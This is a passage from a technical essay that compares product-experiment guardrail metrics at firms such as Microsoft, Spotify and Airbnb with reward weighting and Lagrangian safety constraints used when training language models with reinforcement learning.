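Here *s* is the reward's saturation, which is where its batch average falls on a scale from the lowest possible score (0) to the highest (1). The exponent γ sets how sharply the weight falls as *s* rises. At γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO.

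Hu and colleagues leave the weighted sum alone and change what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward on a large scale can dominate it. In their example, one reward out of three accounts for 91% of the variance. They replace the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on scale:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

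This multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number. It changes how strongly one prompt counts relative to others in the batch, but within a group the update favours the same answers as before. In the example with helpfulness and formatting, formatting would still have more influence.

The invented group of 16 answers illustrates the differences. The figures are based on equal starting weights and a batch with the same averages as the group.

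| Method | Right, well formatted (7 answers) | Right, badly formatted (1) | Wrong, well formatted (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.13 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| GDPO | +1.26 | −2.87 | −0.74 |
| GDPO with stage-aware weights | +1.70 | 0.00 | −1.48 |
| Saturation-aware weights, γ = 1 | +0.52 | +0.26 | −0.48 |
| Correlation normalisation | +0.46 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

The signs and the ratios within each row matter more than the sizes, because GDPO and the two methods built on it rescale the results afterwards. Only saturation-aware weighting reinforces the correct but badly formatted answer. Whether that is desirable depends on why the developer wanted the format. If another program has to read the answer, a badly formatted one may be useless.

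Wang and colleagues compared most of these methods directly by training a 7B DeepSeek model to give correct and short answers. Its average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 47.8% before training, 33.2% after GRPO, 42.6% after GDPO, 47.4% with stage-aware weights and 49.9% with saturation-aware weights. Each method had two or three training runs, and the gap between the last two methods is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Both weighting methods cut the average answer from 2,212 tokens to about 855.

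The average also hides a large loss on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 28.3% even with saturation-aware weights, and to 8.3% with GRPO. Gains on easier problems made up for it, including a rise from 60.0% to 77.0% on the MATH500 benchmark. A developer who looked only at the average would think that the best method had shortened the answers without any loss of accuracy.

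He and colleagues report that stage-aware weights improved tool calling by up to one percentage point and added less than 3% to training time. An older method, which adjusts weights by comparing the rewards' gradients, added about 160% to 190% to training time. They also found gains in summarisation, but the same AI judge supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so we can't tell whether the summaries were better or just better suited to that judge. Adding a constant to all of a reward's scores also changes their mean, and therefore the reward's weight, although it gives the model no new information.

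Hu and colleagues' largest model solved 24.1% of a set of unseen programming problems when trained with correlation normalisation, compared with 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO. However, 80.7% of its programs ran without errors, compared with 85.5% with GRPO.

None of these formulas can determine how much a goal is worth. Ichihara and colleagues point out that giving every reward equal influence is a poor choice when one concerns safety and another style, or when one reward model is less reliable. Saturation-aware weighting assumes that the model can reach the top score. If a flawed scorer keeps the average low, the reward keeps a high weight even when the model has little room to improve. The method also lowers the weight of goals the model has nearly mastered, so performance on them can decline. A developer who needs performance on a goal to stay above a firm minimum can use Lagrange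 multipliers, which raise that reward's weight whenever the policy falls below the minimum.

### From a population metric to a score for one output

An A/B test compares one number per group, which can be a ratio, a median or anything else the analyst can compute from the whole group's data, so the analyst never has to score individual users. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every output, and the average of those scores should rise when the metric the developer cares about rises. For many metrics, there is no obvious way to define such a score.

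Cognition, the company behind the code editor Windsurf, faced this problem when it worked with Applied Compute to train SWE-check, a model that looks for bugs in a programmer's latest changes. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) scores each output τ on precision, *P*(τ), the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall, *R*(τ), the share of real bugs that the model reported. If there are no bugs and the model reports none, both are 1. If there are bugs but the model reports none, or there are no bugs but it reports some, both are 0.

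They wanted to maximise a combination of average precision and average recall over all outputs. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) gives the formula:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\, P_{\text{pop}}\, R_{\text{pop}}}{\beta^2 P_{\text{pop}} + R_{\text{pop}}}$$

The subscript marks an average over the population of outputs. A smaller β gives more weight to precision. Early versions used β = 1, and when staff tried these versions, they flagged many harmless changes as bugs, so the team switched to β = 0.5.

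Computing *F* for each output and using it as the reward does not work, because the average of the *F* scores differs from the *F* score of the averages. Suppose model X produces one output with precision 1 and recall 0.5, and another with precision 0.5 and recall 1, while model Y scores 0.72 on both measures every time. The average of the individual *F* scores is 0.69 for X and 0.72 for Y, so training on them would favour Y. But X is better on the population metric, the *F* score of the averages, which is 0.75 for X and 0.72 for Y.

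The team's solution, which it calls reward linearization, is to approximate the curved formula by a flat one near the model's starting performance:

$$F_\beta \approx F_{\text{start}} + x\,(P_{\text{pop}} - P_{\text{start}}) + y\,(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{start}})$$

The slopes *x* and *y* measure how much *F* improves for a small gain in precision or recall. In a formula that only adds and multiplies by constants, the average of the individual scores does equal the score of the averages. The team could therefore replace the population averages with *P*(τ) and *R*(τ), drop the constants, which have no effect on which outputs score higher, and rescale. The reward became

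$$\text{reward}(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(\tau) + R(\tau)$$

It may seem strange that a team worried about false alarms gave recall twice the weight of precision. Differentiating the formula for *F* gives the ratio of the slopes:

$$\frac{x}{y} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(\frac{R_{\text{start}}}{P_{\text{start}}}\right)^2$$

If the team took its slopes directly from this formula, giving precision half the weight of recall means that recall started at about 35% of precision. A model that misses most bugs gains more from finding another one than from avoiding another false alarm. From the same start, β = 1 would have given precision one eighth the weight of recall, so changing β to 0.5 did make precision four times as important relative to recall.

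These weights are exchange rates derived from a metric the team chose, but they hold only near the starting point. If precision began at 0.60 and recall rose from 0.21 to 0.40, the right weight on precision would rise from about 0.5 to 1.8. Feng and colleagues kept the weights fixed because the slopes did not change drastically in their runs. They suggest recalculating the slopes during training if performance moves further.

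Applied Compute had to convert speed in a similar way. It recorded how long staff waited before doing something else after starting an early version of SWE-check. Staff moved on within 5 seconds in 49% of 538 cases, and within 20 seconds in 74%. The team used this distribution to give each output a penalty that grew with the share of users who would already have left by the time it appeared.

When Feng and colleagues included that penalty from the start, the model tended to become very fast and miss real bugs, much as Liu and colleagues' models learned brevity before accuracy. They therefore trained for bug detection first and added the penalty only in a shorter second phase. Early in that phase, the model got faster with little loss of accuracy, but the losses later grew. The team chose where to stop based on how people used the product. The finished model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus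 4.6 on bugs like those in its training data, but remained 0.29 behind in *F* score on bugs from Cognition's own code.

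## Guardrail metrics and the decision to launch

A weighted sum lets a gain on one metric offset a loss on another. A firm that wants to prevent this can make the second metric a guardrail. Crash rates and loading times are common guardrails.

### Four classes of metric

Most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment, which *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) sorts into four classes: data quality, OEC, guardrail and diagnostic metrics.

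Data quality metrics show whether the experiment itself worked. One of the most effective compares the actual sizes of the two groups with their planned sizes. If a test should split a million users evenly but has 502,000 in one group and 498,000 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 16,000 tests. More likely, a fault has removed a particular kind of user from one group, so the groups are no longer comparable. This happened when Microsoft's news site MSN lengthened a slide show from 12 images to 16. Engagement appeared to fall, and the treatment group had too few users. Some people had used the longer slide show so much that the software misclassified them as bots and dropped them from the analysis. After the team adjusted the bot filter, the results showed a big increase in engagement.

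OEC metrics, such as Bing's sessions per user, measure whether a change succeeded. Page load time is a typical guardrail metric. Almost any new feature makes a page slightly larger and slower, so teams accept small increases in load time and generally reject large ones.

Diagnostic metrics track individual features and help explain the other results. When MSN moved a block of links from near the bottom of its home page to a higher position, the click rate on that block fell by 40%, because the number of times users saw it rose by 200% while clicks on it rose by 74%. Clicks on the page as a whole barely changed and revenue went up, so the team judged the move a success, though a guardrail on the block's click rate would have stopped it.

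Even a sensible guardrail can give a false alarm. In another MSN test, links opened in a new browser tab, and the home page's average load time rose by 8.3%. Control users returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory. Users with the new tabs didn't need to reload it, and without those fast reloads the average went up, even if the page was no slower.

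An average can also hide a breach. Bing tested a new way of placing adverts that was meant to raise revenue while keeping the number of adverts roughly the same. Revenue rose by 2.3% and adverts per page fell by 0.6%, but the fall came entirely from pages that users reached by pressing the back button. On the first page of results after a query, which mattered more, the number of adverts rose by 0.3%, and the team concluded that the test had missed its goal.

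### Evidence of no harm

A guardrail that blocks a change only when the metric gets significantly worse can miss real harm, because the test may be too small to detect it. In one MSN experiment, page views per user rose by 0.5%, a difference that often matters to a site of that size. The result was not significant, but the confidence interval extended about 5% either way, and the test had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was 7.8% or larger. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that the team therefore could not assume page views had stayed the same.

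Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, distinguishes between finding no evidence of harm and finding evidence that any harm is below a stated limit. A non-inferiority test looks for the second. The team chooses a margin *m*, the largest loss it will tolerate, and the change passes only if

$$\hat{\Delta} - 1.96 \times SE > -m$$

where the left-hand side is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the effect.

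In an example from Spotify's *Lesson 1*, part of a course on experimentation, purchases per visitor change by −0.2%, with an interval from −0.7% to +0.3%. The table compares this result with those of a smaller test and a much larger one that have the same estimate. The user counts are invented, and the margin is 1%.

| Users per group | Estimate | 95% interval | Significant harm? | Loss above 1% ruled out? |
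|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −0.2% | −1.2% to +0.8% | No | No |
| 400,000 | −0.2% | −0.7% to +0.3% | No | Yes |
| 10 million | −0.2% | −0.3% to −0.1% | Yes | Yes |

A rule that rejects a change only when a test shows significant harm would approve this one after either smaller test and reject it after the largest, which rewards teams for collecting less data. If a change truly cut purchases by 1%, the test with 100,000 users per group would show significant harm only half the time, and the one with 25,000 would show it about one time in six. Under the non-inferiority rule, a change that bad would pass only 2.5% of the time, whatever the size of the test. A small test hurts the team that runs it under this rule, because the team cannot show that a harmless change is harmless.

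The non-inferiority rule is more demanding to use because teams have to choose the margin. Schultzberg says that Spotify teams commonly start by checking for significant harm, and that almost all of them use non-inferiority tests within a year.

### Choosing the margin

A margin has to be small enough to exclude losses that matter and large enough for the firm to test. Nettiksimmons (2019), in *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, written at the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix, limits the margin to less than the gain that the current version brought when the firm introduced it. If the current recommendation system raised sales by 2% and the firm allows its replacement to lose 2%, the replacement could pass the test and still be no better than having no recommendation system.

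Nettiksimmons also borrows a check from European guidelines for drug trials. The team imagines an interval that lies entirely between the margin and zero, which would mean the new version is certainly worse but within the limit. If the team would be unhappy to launch on that result, the margin is too wide.

The cost of a narrow margin follows from the sample-size formula. If the new version is really no worse, the number of users needed in each group is

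$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + z)^2\,\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation between users and *z* depends on the power the team wants, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. In Nettiksimmons's example, satisfaction on a five-point scale has a standard deviation of 1. Ruling out a drop of 0.1 with 90% power takes 2,103 people in each group, and ruling out a drop of 0.05 takes four times as many. If the new version is actually worse by 0.01, it sits closer to the limit, and the first test needs about 2,600 people instead.

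Noisy metrics therefore need many users to work as guardrails. In the first section's example of visits per user, 100,000 users in each group gave an interval of about ±1%. To rule out a loss of 0.5% with 80% power, the firm would need about 900,000 in each group. Microsoft's advice to use sessions per user as a guardrail works best for firms with very many users or for catching changes that do a lot of damage.

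Spotify advises teams to define their guardrails before an experiment starts, because people who have already seen the results will explain away a loss. The same problem arises if the team chooses the margin afterwards.

### Spotify's rule

Schultzberg and colleagues set out the full rule by which Spotify's experimentation system recommends a launch. All four conditions must hold:

1. At least one success metric has improved significantly.
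2. Every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test.
3. No success, guardrail or deterioration metric has become significantly worse.
4. No quality test has found a fault in the experiment, such as groups of the wrong size.

Deterioration metrics are important business measures that Spotify checks only for significant harm. It accepts this weaker standard because nobody has to choose a margin. Spotify also applies the check to guardrails, because teams sometimes set margins wider than they need and because a test has one sample size for all its metrics. A sample large enough for the noisiest metric can detect very small losses on the others.

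Several success metrics give a useless change several chances to pass, so Spotify divides the permitted error rate among them. A change must pass every guardrail, however, so adding guardrails never makes a harmful change easier to launch, and the error rate for each can stay the same. But adding guardrails can also cause good changes to fail.

Suppose a change does no harm at all and each guardrail test has 80% power, which here means an 80% chance of passing such a change. If there are *G* guardrails and they are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is

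$$P(\text{all pass}) = 0.8^{G}$$

If a team follows the usual advice and plans every test at 80% power, and the tests are independent, a harmless change has a 33% chance of passing five guardrails and an 11% chance of passing ten. With five, the team would reject about two out of three harmless changes on the guardrails alone.

Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by raising the power of each test. If the firm is willing to reject a good change with probability *β*, it should plan every guardrail test and every success test at a power of

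$$1 - \frac{\beta}{G+1}$$

The extra 1 in the denominator accounts for the requirement that a success metric improves. With five guardrails and *β* = 20%, each test needs 96.7% power. A good change then fails each of the six tests with a probability of at most 3.3%, so the probability that it fails at least one is at most 20%, however the metrics are related.

The deterioration and quality tests can also reject a good change by mistake. If *α*₋ is the total false-alarm rate that the firm allows them, the required power becomes

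$$1 - \frac{\beta - \alpha_-}{(1-\alpha_-)(G+1)}$$

At *α*₋ = 1%, a value that Schultzberg and colleagues describe as common, this raises the required power only from 96.7% to 96.8%.

They tested the correction on simulated experiments with five success metrics, five guardrails, two further deterioration metrics and two quality tests. When all the metrics were independent, the uncorrected rule approved a truly good change only 26% of the time. Dividing the error rates by the number of tests, the standard remedy for multiple tests, raised this to 32%, and their correction raised it to 86%. When the success and guardrail metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the uncorrected rule approved 62% of good changes and the corrected one 95%, well above the target of 80%. The correction is designed for the worst case, so a firm whose guardrails tend to move together will run larger tests than it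 needs.

Going from 80% to 96.7% power takes about 83% more users. The visits example would need roughly 1.65 million users instead of 900,000. A firm that cannot find the extra users could widen its margins by about 35%, or use fewer guardrails. Schultzberg and colleagues have seen experimenters leave metrics out because including them would make the test too large. If those experimenters still look at the omitted metrics before deciding, they run the same risk of a wrong decision without having calculated it.

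Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) reports results under such strict standards. In the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, about 12% of tests find an improvement worth launching. About 64% are informative, which includes tests that detect harm or a clear lack of effect. Spotify counts a neutral result as informative only if the test had enough power on every metric.

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (2026) reports that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent losses in secondary metrics such as session length, crash rates and retention. Neither the AI judges that score changes in advance nor any other offline test had flagged those losses. The 42% probably overstates how often guardrails catch real harm, since Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* explains that the figure includes experiments whose success metric failed to improve.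 Even so, these changes had all looked good enough to try on users. An AI judge of quality is much like a reward model, so a reward model may miss similar losses.

### Escalation at Airbnb

Airbnb, the home-rental company, uses guardrails mainly to stop one team from improving its own metrics at another's expense. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) summarises an account by Tatiana Xifara, a data scientist at the firm. There are three guardrails:

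- The impact guardrail flags a change if a metric falls by more than a threshold *t*.
- The power guardrail requires the standard error to be below a set fraction of *t*, for example 0.8*t*, so that a team cannot pass by running a tiny test.
- The third guardrail flags any statistically significant loss, however small, on especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

This is much more lenient than a non-inferiority test. Suppose the standard error is exactly 0.8*t* and the impact guardrail is applied to the measured change. A change that truly reduces the metric by *t* would go unflagged half the time, and one that reduces it by 2*t* would go unflagged about 11% of the time. At the same precision, a change would need a measured gain of almost 0.6*t* to pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of *t*. The third guardrail adds nothing here, because a measured loss would have to exceed about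 1.6*t* to be significant, and the first guardrail would already have flagged it. The third guardrail can flag additional changes only when the standard error falls below about half of *t*.

Airbnb can tolerate flags on harmless changes because a flag starts a discussion among the affected teams and does not block the launch. The system flags about 25 experiments a month, and the firm stops about five after review. Reviewers can decide that a gain on one metric is worth a loss on another, which Spotify's written rule does not allow for. However, people who want to launch may sway the discussion, and harmful changes that the system does not flag never reach review.

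Airbnb can also raise the threshold for tests with fewer users, so that they don't have to run much longer than others. With a quarter of the users, the standard error doubles, so *t* would have to double too. The higher threshold is reasonable if the change will only reach those users, since the total loss stays small, but it is riskier if Airbnb plans to extend the change to everyone.

### How a guardrail improved a design

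Guardrails can also help a team improve an idea. In the Bing test described at the start, the first version of the advert links failed on the user metrics, probably because of the extra vertical space. That gave the team something specific to fix. If the team had used a weighted sum with a high weight on revenue, it might have launched that version anyway, and if it had treated the guardrails as a simple veto, it would have ended the project.

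The team required adverts with and without links to occupy the same height on average, so Bing could show about three of the new adverts where it had shown four of the old ones (Dmitriev, 2016, *A/B Testing at Scale*). The new version was also 5 milliseconds slower. Under these conditions, three adverts with links still earned more than four without them.

Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, calls the final effect on users "neutral" without stating a margin, so readers cannot tell how large a loss the test ruled out. But the redesign removed the harm that the first version had visibly caused. It also replaced a limit on users' engagement, which the team could check only after a test, with one that the team could build into the page beforehand. A developer constraining a language model during training needs the second kind of limit, because the training procedure has to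 score each output before any user reacts to it.

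## Guardrails as constraints during training

A developer can build a limit into reinforcement learning by searching for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep another score within bounds. This constraint affects what the model learns at every training step, whereas developers use a launch guardrail to decide whether to accept a finished change.

### Turning a limit into a price

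Let *c*(*x*, *y*) be the cost of output *y* to prompt *x*, meaning any score that should stay low. If *d* is the highest average cost the developer will accept, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

The training procedure can only make high-scoring outputs more probable, so it cannot apply this condition directly. The usual solution is to move the limit into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

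$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Here λ is a penalty weight called a Lagrange multiplier. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the Lagrangian and adjusts λ to minimize it. While the average cost is above *d*, raising λ lowers the Lagrangian, so the penalty weight grows. Once the average cost is below *d*, the Lagrangian is smallest at λ = 0, so the penalty weight shrinks.

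In practice the two take turns. The procedure updates the policy with *r* − λ*c* as the reward, measures the average cost of its outputs, and then updates the multiplier with a step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{c} - d)\big)$$

Suppose the guardrail metric is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, so that its average is the harm rate. With a harm rate of 0.05, a limit of 0.02 and a step size of 10, λ rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.3 in one step. If λ was 1, it is now 1.3, and a harmful answer needs 1.3 more points of reward than a harmless one to have the same total after the penalty. If the harm rate later drops to 0.01 and stays there, λ falls by 0.1 per step and reaches zero after 13 steps.

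The training signal is still a weighted sum of scores, but the developer chooses the limit and the procedure finds the weight, λ. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness", after the economist's term for how much the objective falls when a limit is tightened slightly. They prove that when the objective includes a KL penalty, the best policy's average harmfulness never rises as λ increases. This lets them find the right λ by repeatedly halving an interval, and they use it to choose among a model's answers without retraining the model. They also show that when the limit affects which policy is best, that policy's average harmfulness equals the limit.

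Measured costs are noisy. If the true harm rate is 5%, the rate measured in a batch of 512 answers, the size DeepSeek used, has a standard error of about one percentage point, enough to move λ by about 0.1 in either direction at each step. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that handle images as well as text, therefore uses a moving average of the cost. It also divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ so that updates do not grow with λ. At λ = 0.3, the reward has 77% of the weight and the cost has 23%.

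The KL penalty can work in the same way. A fixed coefficient, like DeepSeek's 0.001, is a price without a limit. Many developers instead choose a target for the KL divergence and adjust the coefficient β:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + \eta\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{KL} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)\right)$$

If the target is 0.5, the measured divergence is 0.6 and η = 0.1, the coefficient rises by 2%. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that a coefficient adjusted this way behaves like a Lagrange multiplier, with the target as the limit on divergence.

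### A ceiling on the reward itself

Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints in a less familiar way, to stop training from raising a reward too far. To their knowledge, they were the first to study overoptimisation in composite rewards. If a reward stops indicating quality above a certain value, a developer should want training to raise it to that value and no further.

They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of written conversations between people. Given part of a conversation, the model had to produce the next reply, for which it received two rewards:

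- METEOR measures how closely the reply matches the one in the transcript, counting shared words, synonyms and phrasing.
- The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as giving information or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

To judge the results, they used an evaluation score that was not part of the reward. It averaged six other metrics, three for overlap with the reference text and three for the variety of the output. They deliberately picked metrics for which Goodhart's law held and did not try to model human preferences.

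They first trained models on METEOR alone and on intent alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score peaks the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, and it did not peak where the two separate proxy points meet. The rewards are correlated, so raising one also changes the other, and a ceiling found for METEOR alone may be wrong for a model that is also learning to match intent. The thresholds in their main experiments were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

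They compared five methods, all built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | What training maximises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Both rewards, with fixed weights | KL divergence near a target |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to both proxy points, with fixed weights | None |
| All-PPO | Both rewards, with fixed weights | Each reward at most its proxy point, and KL near a target |
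| μ-PPO | Similarity to the original model | Each reward at least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Similarity to the original model | Each reward equal to its proxy point |

The last two methods are designed to change the model as little as possible while treating the rewards as conditions to meet. Under μ-PPO, a reward's weight falls towards zero once the reward passes its threshold, so training no longer pushes the reward up, although it can still drift. Under ξ-PPO, the weight can become negative, which penalizes outputs that score above the proxy point.

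Over five runs of 128,000 steps, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Plain PPO did worse, even though its weights were the best found in ten preliminary runs, as many as the team used to find the proxy points. With three times as much training, ξ-PPO's score was more stable than PPO's. All-PPO respected its ceilings but performed less well, probably because its objective pushed the rewards up while its limits pushed them down. In an example run, its multipliers swung widely.

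The evaluation score depended on where the ceiling on each reward was set. With thresholds 10% lower (about 0.21 for METEOR), the score rose faster but levelled off at a lower value. With thresholds 10% higher, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, which made the score worse. Thresholds that accounted for the correlation between rewards worked better than those found for each reward separately.

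Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds within a single run of 256,000 steps, checking the evaluation score along the way. This gave good results with far less computation than ten preliminary runs and a final one, which take about 1.4 million steps. However, few pairs of thresholds were achievable, so the search may have started close to a good one. In the version of their paper presented at a 2024 conference, they added a third reward, BLEU, and again beat PPO with about a third of the training steps. BLEU was also one of the six metrics in their evaluation score, so unless they changed the score for this test, it was no longer independent of the training reward.

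The experiments used one dataset, an early model and an evaluation score designed to reveal the problem, so they cannot show how well ceilings would work in a modern chatbot. They also used that score both to find the thresholds and to compare the methods. They therefore show that a developer with a trusted measure during training can use it to decide when to stop raising each reward. They do not show that people would prefer the resulting replies, and a developer without a trusted measure cannot locate the ceiling.

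Firms do not normally cap the metric they want an experiment to improve. The closest equivalent is Bing's alert for suspiciously high revenue, but an automatic cap would have rejected longer advert headlines, which really did increase revenue.

### Separate models for reward and cost

Most developers think of the constraint as a limit on harmful answers. A single preference score suits this poorly because one answer can be both more helpful and more harmful than another. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply follows the request better than a refusal but is also more harmful, so a labeller who must pick one has to weigh helpfulness against harm.

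In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels were used so that a cost above zero means harmful and one below zero means safe.

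They applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, an open model that often gave harmful answers. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People also found the final model more helpful. Each round used new prompts and new preference data, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone.

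Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. In evaluations by OpenAI's GPT-4, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did.

### Severe failures behind a safe average

Dai and colleagues originally wanted the cost to be at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting weakness "safety compensation". If an extremely cautious answer to one person has a cost of −10 and a harmful answer to another has a cost of 5, the average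 is −2.5 and the model meets the limit.

Their method, RePO, counts only the part of each answer's cost that is above zero:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda \max\{c(x,y),\, 0\}\big]$$

The same two answers now have penalties of 0 and 5λ, where λ is the penalty weight, and making the first answer more cautious gains nothing. The weight rises whenever the batch contains a harmful answer and never falls, though Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable.

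They trained two models with RePO and compared the results with Safe RLHF. Both methods used cost models from the Safe RLHF project, and one of those cost models also provided the first two measures in the table.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Answers within the limit | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
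| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

When Llama was trained with Safe RLHF, low-cost answers clearly compensated for high-cost ones. The average cost was far below zero, but 23% of answers were still above the limit. RePO reduced that share to under 9%. According to the reward model's scores, RePO also made answers slightly more helpful than before training, whereas Safe RLHF made them less helpful.

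RePO still doesn't forbid any particular answer. At λ = 2, an answer with a cost of 5 loses 10 points, so it can outscore a harmless one if its reward is 11 points higher. The proof that RePO is equivalent to a limit on every answer requires a penalty that can grow without bound, and the cap prevents that.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a rectified penalty but apply it to the average:

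$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \max\{\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d,\, 0\}$$

Here λ is fixed, which avoids the instability of an adjustable multiplier. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a penalty weight of 1,000 guarantees that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most 0.01, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate weight in their experiments, so the guaranteed bound is looser. They acknowledge that their method enforces safety on average and not for each answer, which means safer answers can still compensate for unsafe ones. A limit on the worst answer, they say, would make training brittle.

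### Confidence and stability

An average measured on a sample may be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two steps. They first train the model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost. They then run the finished model on prompts they had set aside and accept it only if

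$$\bar{c} + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \;\le\; \tau$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the cost over *m* prompts, τ is the limit, δ is the permitted chance of accepting an unsafe model and *t* is the matching value from Student's *t* distribution. If the model fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

This test is the closest counterpart in reward design to a launch guardrail, and it follows the logic of Spotify's non-inferiority tests. One experiment set aside 4,000 prompts. If the costs had a standard deviation of 8 and the developer allowed a 10% chance of error, the average cost on those prompts would have to be at least 0.16 below the limit.

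In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new method never returned an unsafe model. This only just supports the guaranteed failure rate of at most 10%, because a method that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. In another experiment, which used five increasingly strict limits, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each result comes from a single run.

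The guarantee covers only one candidate. If a developer trains ten models that are each just over the limit and tests each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. A firm that reruns an A/B test until the guardrail passes has the same problem.

Alternating updates can also leave the final model with a harm rate above or well below its limit. While the harm rate is above the limit, λ keeps rising, so the penalty is heaviest just as the harm rate reaches the limit. Harm then drops well below the limit, λ falls, and harm climbs back. The average over the cycle may be right, but developers deploy the model from the last step, as Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*.

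They illustrate this with a simple problem in which the ordinary updates spiral outwards. With a moderate step size, each update can multiply the distance from the solution by 1.005, which doubles it in about 140 steps. To damp the swings, they base each update of the policy and the multiplier on a prediction of how the other will change. They prove that the last step approaches the best solution for an idealised policy that can assign any probabilities. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets near that solution, with a remaining distance that depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. The proof also assumes that some policy meets every limit with some margin, which may not be true if a developer sets several demanding limits at once.

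### How constraints differ from launch guardrails

Spotify allows a 1% loss of podcast minutes mainly because no test can rule out every loss, however small. Most changes that pass will have reduced podcast listening by much less than 1%, since nobody designed them to reduce it. But if harmful answers earn more reward, training pushes the harm rate up towards whatever limit the developer sets. In theory, the best policy under a limit of 0.02 gives harmful answers 2% of the time. A developer who would be unhappy with that rate should therefore set a stricter limit, even if 2% would be a reasonable margin in an A/B test.

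Rare failures are a problem for both. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear about once every 195 steps in batches of 512, and would add only 0.002 to that batch's harm rate, a tenth of the limit. Penalizing severe failures more heavily helps, but only after one has occurred in the sample. Dai and colleagues partly avoided this problem by adding prompts that provoke failures, which makes failures common enough to train against. Researchers can't add such prompts to an A/B test on ordinary traffic.

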